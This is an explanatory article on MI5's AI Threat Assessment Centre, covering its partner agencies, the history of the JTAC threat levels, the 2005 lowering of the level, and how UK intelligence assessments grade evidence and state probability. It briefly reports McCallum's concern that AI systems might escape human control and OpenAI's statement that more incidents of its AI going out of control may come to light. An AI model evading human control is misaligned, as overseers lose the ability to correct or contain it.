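# MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

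## The announcement and the bodies involved

The AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) is a unit of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service. Its task is to judge which threats involving artificial intelligence are real and to give the rest of government one shared account of them. MI5 set it up during 2026. Director General Sir Ken McCallum announced it on 13 October that year in his annual threat update, a speech at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. The centre draws on experts from three bodies outside MI5: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends the country against cyber attack; and the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the work against serious and organised crime.

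McCallum said the centre was there to "separate the bluster from the realities". Asked how it would work, he said it would give government "a single version ...". These two phrases are still most of what the public knows about the centre's job. Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported both for the technology news site The Next Web and credited the second to Politico Europe. Constantin added that without such a centre, different departments might offer competing views.

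The first phrase is about sorting claims about the dangers of AI, which ministers hear from companies, researchers, campaigners and foreign governments. Some of these sources benefit when a model sounds more or less capable than it is. "Bluster" suggests that McCallum expects exaggeration to be more common than understatement. But a centre that only deflated claims could miss real threats that nobody is talking about. The second phrase identifies government as the customer and leaves open how the centre will settle disagreements among its own experts.

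AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) and a centre for state threats.

McCallum announced the centre in a speech that also dealt at length with hostile states and terrorists. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) reports that he said a "more contested era" had replaced the stability of the post-Cold War years. MI5's caseload of state threats has quadrupled in a decade, and the service now spends more of its resources on them than it did during the Cold War. He called Russia "aggressor number one". According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said that the expulsion of 1,000 Russian officials since the invasion of Ukraine had forced Moscow to rely on local volunteers and criminal proxies. Iran also hires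 criminals, and operations connected to it have led to more than 50 arrests in the UK. On terrorism, he said that al-Qaeda and ISIS still direct and inspire attacks, but that the most marked trend of the past year was extreme anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievance turning into terrorist intent. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* includes his account of an investigation into a 13-year-old. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, explained that he answered these threats with a call for resilience in infrastructure, society and technology, and discussed AI under technology.

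McCallum said AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders and could produce propaganda tailored to each reader. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He worried most about AI being used to help with biological weapons, which has not happened yet, and also raised the possibility that AI systems might themselves become a danger. AITAC's work therefore ranges from threats for which MI5 has a few cases in its own files to threats for which no case exists. Pandith wrote that such an initiative made sense because so few barriers keep militant groups from the technology, but she gave it only one sentence and did not examine the centre's design.

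### The four bodies

MI5 has said that the other three bodies contribute experts, but not what each expert does. The account below of what each body could offer is therefore inferred from that body's ordinary work.

MI5, formally the Security Service, operates under the authority of the Home Secretary. The Security Service Act 1989 gives it the function of protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage. Its officers run human agents, carry out surveillance and intercept communications under warrant. They have no power of arrest, so they work with the police when a case needs an arrest. They learn who wants to do harm, whom those people talk to and what tools they have tried. McCallum's remark about terrorists and reconnaissance is an example of this knowledge, which no laboratory test of a model could have produced. In security work, a threat usually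 means intent to do harm combined with the capability to do it, and MI5 knows most about intent.

AISI is strongest on capability, or at least on the part of it that comes from the model. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government of Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, then broke that department up, and under the changes in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. (Some older material, including the footer of AISI's own website, still gives the former department.)

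AISI's scientists set models difficult tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far they get. They also study whether the protections that developers build into models hold up. In the week of McCallum's speech, they were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At the end of November, they judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). MI5 would find it hard to produce such findings alone. But the tests cannot show who would use a model in real life, or whether that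 person has the patience, money and skill to use its answers.

The institute's position is also unsettled. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China as they build more powerful AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Taylor also described it as on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. AISI has relied heavily on cooperation with the companies whose models it tests, and if that cooperation weakened, it would probably hurt AITAC too.

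The NCSC, which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for which the Foreign Secretary is responsible. It advises organisations on protecting themselves and helps manage the response when a serious attack succeeds, so its staff see attacks from the victims' side and across many victims at once. In a lecture to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed that around 75% of these had links to state actors, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The percentage is a poor guide to who attacks British companies in general, because it covers only incidents that reached the NCSC and leaves out small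 criminal attacks that companies deal with themselves.

NCSC analysts already make forecasts about AI. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers current AI-enabled threats and projects them to 2028, and its *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Part of the reasoning behind that warning is that organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" have carried known weaknesses for years, and AI makes those weaknesses quicker to find and exploit. This matters for a joint centre because the same model is a larger threat to a badly maintained network than to a well-maintained one, and the NCSC is the contributor that knows the state of the networks.

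The NCA is a non-ministerial department, so no minister runs it day to day, although the Home Secretary sets its strategic priorities. Parliament created it through the Crime and Courts Act 2013. It works on drug trafficking, fraud, child sexual abuse, money laundering and cyber crime, and unlike MI5 it has officers who can make arrests. It will probably contribute knowledge of criminal markets, such as which tools offenders buy, what they pay and which tools they soon abandon. Criminals who work for profit have a reason to ignore hype, so their habits are a fair indication of which AI tools are useful in practice. Another reason to include the agency is that if Russia and Iran now act through hired criminals, as McCallum said, a case that begins as organised crime may end as a state threat, and neither MI5 nor the NCA would see all of it. The NCA's National Strategic Assessment for 2026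 touches on the same subject. An article from the defence company BAE Systems, which the trade association techUK (2026) published in June, cited it in a discussion of geopolitical instability and hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war.

The NCSC already publishes its own projections about AI, AISI publishes a report on trends in advanced AI, and the NCA assesses serious crime every year. Each starts from different evidence, so a minister who read all three could find different accounts of the same danger. MI5 has not said whether these separate publications will continue unchanged, or whether AITAC's assessment will take precedence where they differ.

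### Collecting, assessing and deciding

Intelligence work in the UK, as in most democracies, separates three activities that outsiders often confuse. Collection is gathering information, whether from an agent, an intercepted message, a seized laptop or a test of a model. Assessment is judging what the information means taken together, and how likely that judgement is to be right. Policy is deciding what to do. AITAC's name and both of McCallum's phrases describe its work as assessment.

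A recent case illustrates the difference between collecting intelligence, assessing it and deciding what to do about it. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence that AI had assisted the previous week's cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry. Nobody has said publicly that AITAC examined the attack, so the example is only illustrative. Collection might mean obtaining server logs, samples of malicious code and an AI company's records of how someone used an account. An assessor would then ask whether the logs show that an AI tool was used, whether the attackers would have got in without it, and whether they could do the same to a hospital. The answers might be "probably", "we cannot tell" and "unlikely this year". Ministers would still have to decide whether to accuse a foreign government, replace the ministry's old systems or make companies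 report such incidents.

Officials keep the activities apart because one can bias another. An agency that has spent years recruiting a source has reason to believe him, so it helps if someone else assesses what he says. A minister who has already announced a policy has reason to prefer an assessment that supports it. Given this separation, the more plausible reading of "a single version of the truth" is the narrower one, that AITAC would give ministers a common set of facts. Two ministers could accept the same judgement about the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a water company and still disagree about whether to regulate, spend money or wait.

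In practice, the four bodies keep these roles separate to different degrees. MI5 both collects intelligence and assesses it. The NCSC assesses threats, handles incidents and tells organisations how to defend themselves. AISI produces much of its own evidence by running tests, and since July it has also been close to decision-makers. The changes that brought it to the Cabinet Office also created an AI Taskforce there, chaired by Lord Vallance, to drive the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

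The day before McCallum's speech, AISI and the NCSC also joined two departments in a government announcement on AI risks. It included a plan to extend pilots in which AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The government also promised to look at how organisations could report near misses, and to consider stronger protection through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law on the security of essential services. The two bodies were separately working on how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. This is not improper, since ministers need technical advice to design policy, but it means that the same small pool of specialists may help to judge a threat and then to design the response. Placing AITAC in MI5, at some distance from the taskforce, could reduce this overlap, though MI5 has not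 given that as a reason.

### What MI5 has not disclosed

MI5 has not publicly named AITAC's head or disclosed its staff numbers, budget or exact start date. It has not published terms of reference, which would normally set out what a unit covers and whom it reports to. No assessment by the centre has appeared in public. News coverage up to early December 2026 had not provided any of this information.

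The missing staffing details matter more than the missing budget figure. "Draws on experts" could describe forty people who have moved to Thames House for two years, or six MI5 analysts who telephone outside specialists. The second arrangement would be cheap and quick to set up, but it would leave the judgement with people who may not be able to tell when a technical claim is wrong. It would also help to know whether the head is a career intelligence officer or a scientist.

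The most serious gap in what is publicly known about AITAC is its terms of reference. McCallum spoke about terrorists, hostile states, biological weapons and AI systems that might escape human control, but only a written remit would settle which of these AITAC covers. Loss of human control fits awkwardly in a centre that looks for actors with hostile intent, and AISI already studies it. A remit would also show whether AITAC may publish. JTAC's assessments are secret, but its national threat level for terrorism is published on sites such as ProtectUK. MI5 has announced no equivalent for AI, so the public currently has no direct way to see AITAC's conclusions or check later whether they were right.

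## MI5's earlier joint centres for terrorism and state threats

AITAC shares Thames House with two older joint centres. JTAC dates from 2003 and the Joint State Threats Assessment Team (JSTAT) from 2017. MI5 has published so little about AITAC that these centres are the best guide to how it may run. Most of the evidence comes from JTAC, whose public record covers more than twenty years and includes one closely studied misjudgement.

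### How JTAC works

The government created JTAC in June 2003 in response to the growing threat from al-Qaeda. MI5's history page *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat* describes the creation of JTAC and of MI5 regional offices as the two major changes that this threat brought to British counter-terrorism.

Information about terrorism was scattered. A clue to a plot in Britain might come from a call intercepted by GCHQ, an agent of the foreign intelligence service MI6, a friendly foreign service or police surveillance. JTAC brought people from these organisations together to read all of it and produce one judgement. In the mid-2000s it received around 1,000 pieces of intelligence a week, according to the *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies.

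Around a dozen departments and agencies sent staff to JTAC. The UK Government's *National Intelligence Machinery*, a Cabinet Office booklet from about 2006, names MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Foreign Office, the Home Office and the police. Each organisation went on paying the people it lent, and JTAC received extra money from the agencies' shared budget for costs such as travel. This arrangement makes a centre cheap to start and keeps its staff in touch with colleagues who hold the raw intelligence, but the centre depends on other managers being willing to give up good people.

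JTAC's head answers directly to the Director General of MI5. When the booklet appeared, the Director General reported on JTAC's performance to the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that assesses intelligence for ministers. A separate board, with a chair from the Cabinet Office, checked that JTAC was listening to the departments that used its work. MI5 is therefore responsible for the centre it houses, but other departments can complain formally if its assessments aren't useful to them.

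JTAC issues warnings about urgent threats, and longer reports on terrorist networks, their methods and how these are changing. It also assesses the threat to particular events and people, and writes reports for particular industries, such as one on rail and underground networks for the transport sector in May 2005. At that time it put the full detail behind its threat levels into highly classified reports and circulated short summaries more widely.

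### The five threat levels

The public part of JTAC's work is the national threat level, a single word for how likely a terrorist attack is. Each threat level corresponds to a response level, which describes how much protective security a site should have. The table is based on ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*.

| Threat level | Likelihood of an attack | Response level | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
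| Low | Highly unlikely | Normal | Routine |
| Moderate | Possible but not likely | Normal | Routine |
| Substantial | Likely | Heightened | Additional measures that a site can sustain, suited to its weak points |
| Severe | Highly likely | Heightened | The same as for Substantial |
| Critical | Highly likely in the near future | Exceptional | Maximum measures against specific threats |

Several of these phrases also appear on the probability yardstick, the intelligence community's scale that ties words to ranges of probability. "Severe" means that an attack is highly likely in the next six months, according to Police Professional's *Forces on alert as terror threat level raised* (2026).

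The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) explains how JTAC chooses a level. JTAC's analysts compare the available intelligence, which is usually fragmentary, with earlier attacks and with events in other countries. They consider the terrorists' capabilities, aims and possible targets. They also estimate how close any plot is to completion, which is largely guesswork when there is no specific intelligence. A level has no expiry date, but JTAC reviews it regularly.

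Ministers do not take part in this decision but "are informed" of it, according to the 2006 paper. The latest change came after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, on 29 April 2026. JTAC completed a review the next day and raised the level from Substantial to Severe. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister at the time, wrote to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee that JTAC had made the assessment independently. The ministers' part was to tell Parliament and set out what the government was doing about the threat (Jarvis, *UK National Threat Level*, 2026). The public notice, the UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), attributed the rise partly to the stabbing and partly to a threat from individuals and small groups with Islamist or extreme right-wing views that had been growing for some time. The level was still Severe on 22 September, when it appeared at the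 top of Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

JTAC sets the threat level independently of ministers, which makes it harder to suspect them of raising it to win support for new powers or holding it down to avoid alarm.

Security staff in government and industry choose the response level based on both the threat level and each site's vulnerability, so a new threat level does not automatically change security measures. As the table shows, the response normally changes only when the threat level rises from Moderate to Substantial or from Severe to Critical. In April 2026 it rose from Substantial to Severe, and the response level for buildings was Heightened at both. ProtectUK still advised businesses to review their security plans and consider extra precautions.

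JTAC's remit has grown. In 2006 it dealt with international terrorism, while MI5 assessed Irish and other domestic terrorism. Since July 2019 the national threat level has covered every form of terrorism, including left-wing and right-wing, according to TwinFM, a news service for building managers. JTAC now also sets the separate level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism, as described in MI5's *Countering terrorism*. AITAC's remit may also change.

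### The lowering of the level in May 2005

In 2005 there were seven threat levels, which were secret, and "Severe" was divided into two grades. JTAC had set the country's level at Severe (General) in November 2003, after credible intelligence of a planned attack. The authorities broke up that plot, but the level stayed the same through 2004 because there were signs of others. At its reviews in November 2004 and February 2005, JTAC knew of no current, credible plot. It did not change the level because it thought some known extremists were "likely" to be planning something.

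By May investigators had followed up and discounted the leads behind that judgement, and on 26 May JTAC lowered the level to Substantial. Arrests and other disruptions in 2004 were also thought to have weakened the terrorists. Dame Eliza Manningham-Buller, then MI5's Director General, later told the Intelligence and Security Committee that this belief had "turned out wrongly". Six weeks after the change, on 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus.

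The May assessment then leaked to the *New York Times*. Reporters focused on JTAC's judgement that no group at that time had both the intent and the ability to attack the UK. Few mentioned the warning in the same summary that an attack might well come without notice.

The Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2006 that lowering the level had been "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available. It even thought Substantial might have been too high by JTAC's own definitions, which reserved that level for cases where terrorists had the capability to attack and a current intention to do so. JTAC had found no such group. It had kept the level at Substantial because it was uneasy about the amount of extremist activity, which shows that its analysts were using discretion as well as a formula.

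The committee also judged that the change was unlikely to have affected the chances of stopping the bombers. Transport security depended on a separate threat level for land transport, which had been at Substantial for some time and did not change in May. The Department for Transport's security team did not tell the transport industries that the national level had changed. The Metropolitan Police told the committee that the change in the national level did not materially affect its counter-terrorism deployments.

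Soon after the bombings, an analyst named Ayers had argued the opposite in a Reuters report in the newspaper Dawn, saying that a lower level would have reduced the security presence and the number of checks in public places. The committee's evidence is a good answer to this for the Underground, because the level that governed security there did not change. Its evidence about the police is weaker, because it rests on what the police said about their own alertness.

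The committee questioned the usefulness of a system in which threat levels could change with little or no practical effect. Manningham-Buller told the committee that officials, ministers and parts of industry were confused by the various schemes for turning threat levels into security measures.

The committee's more important criticism concerned how JTAC presented the limits of its knowledge. By July 2005 MI5 had around 800 main targets for investigation and could cover only some of them. Two of the bombers, Mohammed Siddeque Khan and Shazad Tanweer, had appeared on the edges of earlier investigations, but MI5 had not identified them because other cases looked more urgent. With such limited coverage, a lack of intelligence about a plot was weak evidence that no plot existed. JTAC mentioned this problem in some reports, and in its assessment of 26 May it acknowledged that there might be attack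 planning it did not know about. But its report for the transport sector that month included no explicit warning that someone might be planning an attack undetected, and the front page said there was "no suggestion of a current tangible threat" to the railways or the Underground.

After Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons, the Joint Intelligence Committee had already begun to include a box in its papers for ministers explaining how good the underlying evidence was. JTAC adopted the box only in September 2005, two months after the bombings. The Intelligence and Security Committee asked for an explanation of the limits of the evidence to become a standard part of the threat level system, and for a clearer system and more openness with the public.

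In the summer of 2006, after its own review, the government cut the seven levels to five, introduced three standard response levels and, on 1 August, began publishing the national level. It also told the public that the information behind a level "may well be incomplete". The committee's point about limits has had less effect on what the public sees. When the level rose in April 2026, the government's notice gave reasons for the rise but did not say how much of the threat JTAC thought it could see.

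### The Joint State Threats Assessment Team

JSTAT has been part of MI5 since June 2017. According to MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team*, it assesses threats from foreign states to the UK, its people and its interests overseas. These include espionage, assassination, interference in democracy and threats to economic security. Its officers come from, and write for, a wide range of departments. Like JTAC, it reports to a board of senior officials from the intelligence community and policy departments, and the Director General of MI5 is ultimately responsible for it. It was still listed under that name in MI5's *Sitemap* in April 2026.

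The government kept JSTAT secret for almost three years. When the Home Office confirmed its existence in March 2020, the civil liberties group Statewatch complained that the announcement gave no meaningful details about its operations or accountability. JSTAT still has no known publications, and there is still no public threat level for hostile states. The April 2026 notice mentioned a rise in violence linked to foreign states, including against the Jewish community, but only as background to the terrorism threat level.

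Because of this secrecy, nobody outside government can tell whether JSTAT's judgements have been good. JTAC's mistake in 2005 became public because of a catastrophe, a leak and a parliamentary inquiry. MI5 has been more open about AITAC's existence than it was about JSTAT's, announcing the new centre in the year it was set up, but AITAC has so far followed JSTAT's practice on publishing its work.

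### How far the model suits AI

JTAC and JSTAT each cover a type of adversary, while AITAC covers a technology that terrorists, hostile states and ordinary criminals all use. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the case falls to both JTAC and AITAC, and if Russian intelligence uses an AI agent to break into a power company, it falls to both JSTAT and AITAC. MI5 has not said which centre's judgement would prevail in such cases. Unless there is a rule, the centres at Thames House could produce conflicting assessments instead of the "single version of the truth" that McCallum described.

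Secondment should also work for AITAC, which probably needs it more than JTAC did. Given time, MI5 could have built up its own expertise on terrorism, but it is much less likely to build a laboratory that can compete with AISI's. However, a police officer who moves to JTAC brings knowledge that stays useful for years, whereas a scientist who stops testing models will be out of date within months. So short postings, or a few days a week at each organisation, would suit AITAC better than the usual long secondment.

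MI5 has named only three outside partners for AITAC, while JTAC began with around a dozen organisations. The three do not include MI6, Defence Intelligence or any body that specialises in biology, although McCallum worries most about AI-assisted biological weapons. The public list may be incomplete, or AITAC may get this help from elsewhere in government when needed.

JTAC's independence from ministers would be just as valuable for AI, because ministers have reason to prefer low estimates of the danger if they want economic growth, or high ones if they want new powers over AI companies. MI5 has not said whether AITAC will make its judgements without ministerial approval, but it would be surprising if it did not, since both older centres are supposed to be independent.

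JTAC's method of assessment will be harder to transfer. JTAC assesses whether particular people have both the intent and the capability to attack. Their intent is hard to discover, but the people are identifiable, and they usually acquire capability slowly, through training, money and materials that investigators can monitor. A new AI model can make thousands of people more capable on the same day without changing their intent, and MI5 would see nothing unusual in their behaviour until one of them used it. AITAC will therefore have to assess what a model makes possible before it knows of anyone who intends to use it, which JTAC seldom has to do. According to Constantin, McCallum also spoke of AI itself as "an actor which is smarter than we are", and there is no agreed way to assess the intent of such an actor.

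JTAC can also compare a new threat with many past attacks. AITAC will have some past cases of cyber attacks and fraud to compare with, but none of a biological weapon made with AI's help.

In 2004 and 2005 JTAC reviewed the national threat level about once a quarter. An AI assessment on that timetable could be out of date before the next review, because AI companies often release new models within three months. AITAC could instead tie its reviews to the release of important models, if companies give AISI access early enough.

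That depends on the companies, which own much of the evidence, including the records of what people ask a chatbot to do and of what went wrong in internal tests. JTAC, by contrast, gets most of what it reads from the state's own agencies and their foreign partners. On the day of McCallum's speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents of its AI going out of control might come to light. If the developer is unsure what has happened, AITAC can hardly be certain. AITAC should avoid the mistake JTAC made in its transport report of May 2005, when it gave readers a reassuring summary without saying how little it could see. AITAC could easily copy JTAC's box on the quality of the evidence, and needs it more than JTAC does.

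A public threat level looks like the hardest feature to copy. MI5 has not announced an AI threat level or any plan for one. The terrorism level works tolerably well because it gives the likelihood of one kind of event, and guards and building managers have some idea of how to respond. AI could contribute to fraud, a cyber attack on a hospital or the release of an engineered virus, which differ too much in likelihood and harm for a single level to describe them all. Separate levels for each sector, like the one JTAC set for land transport in 2005, would be more useful. AITAC could then warn water companies about AI-assisted break-ins without suggesting that laboratories faced the same danger.

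## How evidence becomes an assessment

MI5 has not published AITAC's procedure for turning evidence into assessments. The government has published the general standards that its intelligence analysts follow, and AITAC's analysts very probably follow them too.

The standards come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005. Its holder leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government and works in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* requires every member of the profession who does all-source assessment to meet the standards. It is unclear whether a scientist on loan from AISI would count as a member. They would probably need training, because reporting a test result is a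 different skill from judging what an unseen criminal will do next.

The Joint Intelligence Organisation compares analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. "All-source" means the information can be secret or public. Much of it comes from news outlets and think tanks, and the organisation also consults diplomats, academics and companies. Public material is likely to matter more for AI than for terrorism, because researchers and companies publish so much about what models can do.

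PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Some of these aims conflict. An analyst who waits for every relevant source may finish after the minister has decided, and AI itself may have changed by then.

### Setting the question

An assessment normally starts when a "customer", the minister or official who will use it, asks a question. At first the question is often too vague for evidence to settle, such as "How worried should we be about AI and hackers?" Under the UK government's January 2025 version of the framework, analysts are expected to refine the question with the customer, agree a deadline and explain where intelligence cannot help. Sometimes the customer only needs a summary of published material.

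PHIA wants each judgement to be falsifiable, meaning that events could prove it wrong. A judgement should contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a time period. A good question would therefore be "Will this criminal group use an AI agent to disable this company's network within a year?", because someone can check the answer after twelve months.

Analysts may also write about a danger that no customer has asked about, especially to give early warning. AITAC will need this freedom if it is to catch threats that are not yet in the news.

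### Gathering evidence

The analysts then work out what they need to know, compare it with the information they already have, and ask the collecting agencies to fill the most important gaps. If a gap remains, they can use an assumption, but PHIA requires them to make clear which judgements are based on information and which only on assumptions.

They also have to consider how complete, reliable and recent each source is, and whether someone might be trying to deceive them. PHIA has published no guidance on applying these checks to evidence about AI, but the likely weaknesses of each kind can be worked out.

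Secret reporting from informants and intercepted messages is usually the best, and sometimes the only, evidence of what people intend. But people often say things they do not mean. A gang member who tells a friend that an AI will "take down the whole company" may be planning an attack, showing off or repeating something he read. Informants have reasons to make their reports interesting, and many will not understand the technology. One might report that a gang has "a hacking AI" without knowing whether it is a powerful model or an ordinary chatbot with a new name.

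Seized devices and chat logs record what someone typed, so they are better evidence than hearsay. However, a person who asks a chatbot about an attack may be curious or writing a novel rather than planning one. A log may not show whether the user understood the answer, used it or could have found it with a search engine. The last of these concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Researchers try to measure uplift in laboratory trials, but an investigator with one suspect's laptop has no comparison group. Most seized devices also belong to people who were careless enough to get caught, so this evidence may underrepresent more careful users.

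**Model tests**, such as AISI's, are the most direct evidence of what a model can do. Scientists can repeat them and change one condition at a time. But the conditions are artificial. A simulated company network may have no security staff watching it, which makes the model look more dangerous than it would be against a real company. A test can also understate the danger if testers stop after a few days, because a determined criminal would keep adjusting his methods for months.

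**Company misuse reports** draw on real use by large numbers of people, because AI companies can examine how customers use their models. Some publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. But a company can only report what it detects on its own service, and it chooses which cases to publish. Criminals who download a model and run it on their own computers will not appear in its records. Companies also have commercial reasons to look vigilant, and a story about criminals finding a model useful can advertise it.

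Crime data can indicate whether harm is growing overall. For example, the NCSC's 2025 annual review classed 204 of 429 cyber incidents as "nationally significant", according to POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science. That classification is based on severity, so it doesn't show how many attackers used AI. Many victims never find out what tools an attacker used, and some keep quiet about an attack to protect their reputation. A rise in the count may reflect more attacks or just more reporting.

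**Academic studies** usually explain their methods, so other researchers can look for mistakes. But by the time a journal publishes a study, criminals may have moved on to a much stronger model. The participants are often students or other volunteers, who may be less skilled than professional criminals and have less to gain. Researchers also cannot ethically let them carry out a real attack.

A threat needs both intent and capability, which is the best argument for putting MI5 officers and AISI scientists in the same unit.

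### Grading the sources

MI5 has not published its system for grading sources, but the police have published theirs. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* describes a "3×5×2" code, which staff in police forces and partner agencies share as a common way to describe how far to trust a report.

The "3" is the number of grades for the source, which can be a person or a device such as a security camera:

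- 1: reliable
- 2: untested
- 3: not reliable

The "5" is the number of grades for how the source knows the information:

- A: the source knows it first-hand.
- B: the source heard it from someone else, but separate evidence supports it.
- C: the source heard it from someone else, and nothing else supports it.
- D: there is no way to assess it, as with an anonymous tip.
- E: there is reason to think it is false.

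The "2" is the number of handling codes, which determine whether the recipient has to follow special conditions when using the report.

A source must be competent and must have given accurate information in the past to count as reliable. Sources reporting on AI will often lack competence in the subject. For example, an honest informant who has reported accurately on drug deals may be a poor judge of whether a gang's software works.

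Information with the best grade, 1A, can still be wrong. A reliable informant who hears a gang leader boast has first-hand knowledge of the boast, but the boast may be false. Analysts have to be clear about which claim they are grading.

### Weighing rival explanations

PHIA expects analysts to compare hypotheses, particularly when forecasting or when an unlikely event would do great harm. Both conditions apply to many AI threats. The comparison matters because evidence that fits one explanation often fits others just as well.

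Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, described how KGB officers in London in the early 1980s counted the lights that stayed on late at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights made it more likely that officials were planning a strike on the Soviet Union. Jones doubted that this was ever a good indicator and said that he often works late in the same building. The lights would have stayed on during a budget dispute as well as during preparations for a war.

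Suppose a British company receives fraudulent emails in perfect English from a gang that used to make spelling mistakes. The gang may have started using AI, hired a fluent writer or copied a genuine email. Perfect spelling does little to show which explanation is right. If the gang sent 5,000 emails in an hour, each with accurate details about the recipient's job, the AI explanation would be much stronger, because a human writer could not work that fast.

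Analysts should also be able to say what would change their minds. Someone who believes the gang uses AI might decide in advance that a seized laptop with no trace of any AI tool would count against that view. Writing this down beforehand makes such a finding harder to explain away. PHIA also wants a record of the comparison, so that a reviewer can see which explanations the analysts considered and why they rejected some of them.

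### Stating a probability

Words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation, developed a common scale for them in the early 2000s, and analysts across the intelligence community now use an updated version. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version of this probability yardstick.

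| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | More than 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to less than 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to less than 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because a figure such as 55% would usually suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The scale also discourages sentences such as "if X happens, Y might happen", which sound like judgements but do not indicate how likely Y is.

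The ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is about 22% has to decide whether "highly unlikely" or "unlikely" is closer. Readers also need to see the table, because without it they could easily take "realistic possibility" to mean one chance in ten, when it means nearly one in two.

The NCSC used the yardstick in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an all-source assessment from May 2025 that drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public information. Its judgements cover most of the scale. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that criminal use of AI would increase by 2027, and saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by then if defences failed to keep up. It judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027, and saw only a "remote chance" that everyone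 would have AI for cyber defence by that year.

These judgements are much more useful than a general warning, but some would be hard to check. The NCSC did not define an "advanced" attack, and "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. It also judged that keeping pace with the most capable AI would "almost certainly" be critical to cyber resilience for a decade. That would be even harder to check, because people could disagree about what "critical" means whatever happened.

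### Why confidence is different from probability

The yardstick shows how likely analysts think something is. A separate confidence rating of High, Moderate or Low shows how solid the basis for that judgement is. Analysts base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement explaining the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it.

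Two estimates can have the same probability but different levels of confidence. The chance of rolling a six on a die is about 17%, which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. Anyone who has examined the die can say this with high confidence, and watching another hundred rolls would barely change the estimate. An analyst might also put the chance of an attack by a little-known gang at 17%, but with low confidence, because the only evidence is one informant and a two-year-old test. A single new report could move that estimate to 5% or 50%.

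Low confidence therefore does not mean low probability. A minister should be less reassured by "highly unlikely, low confidence" than by "highly unlikely, high confidence". It may be sensible to pay for better information, or to take cheap precautions in the meantime.

A low confidence rating on the front page of JTAC's transport report of May 2005 would have made the same finding less reassuring.

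The published version of the NCSC's 2025 assessment gives no confidence ratings and does not identify which judgement is most at risk. It includes the warning that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55% to 75% chance that the subject will surprise the NCSC's own analysts.

AITAC will often have to give its assessments low confidence ratings, even when its work is careful, because AI changes quickly and much of the information belongs to companies. This may disappoint customers who were promised "a single version of the truth".

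### Challenge and release

Colleagues review the draft before release. Under the framework, reviewers should check the facts, the reasoning and the use of the standards, and experienced analysts should challenge work from outside their own field. Someone who disagrees can take the objection to more senior managers.

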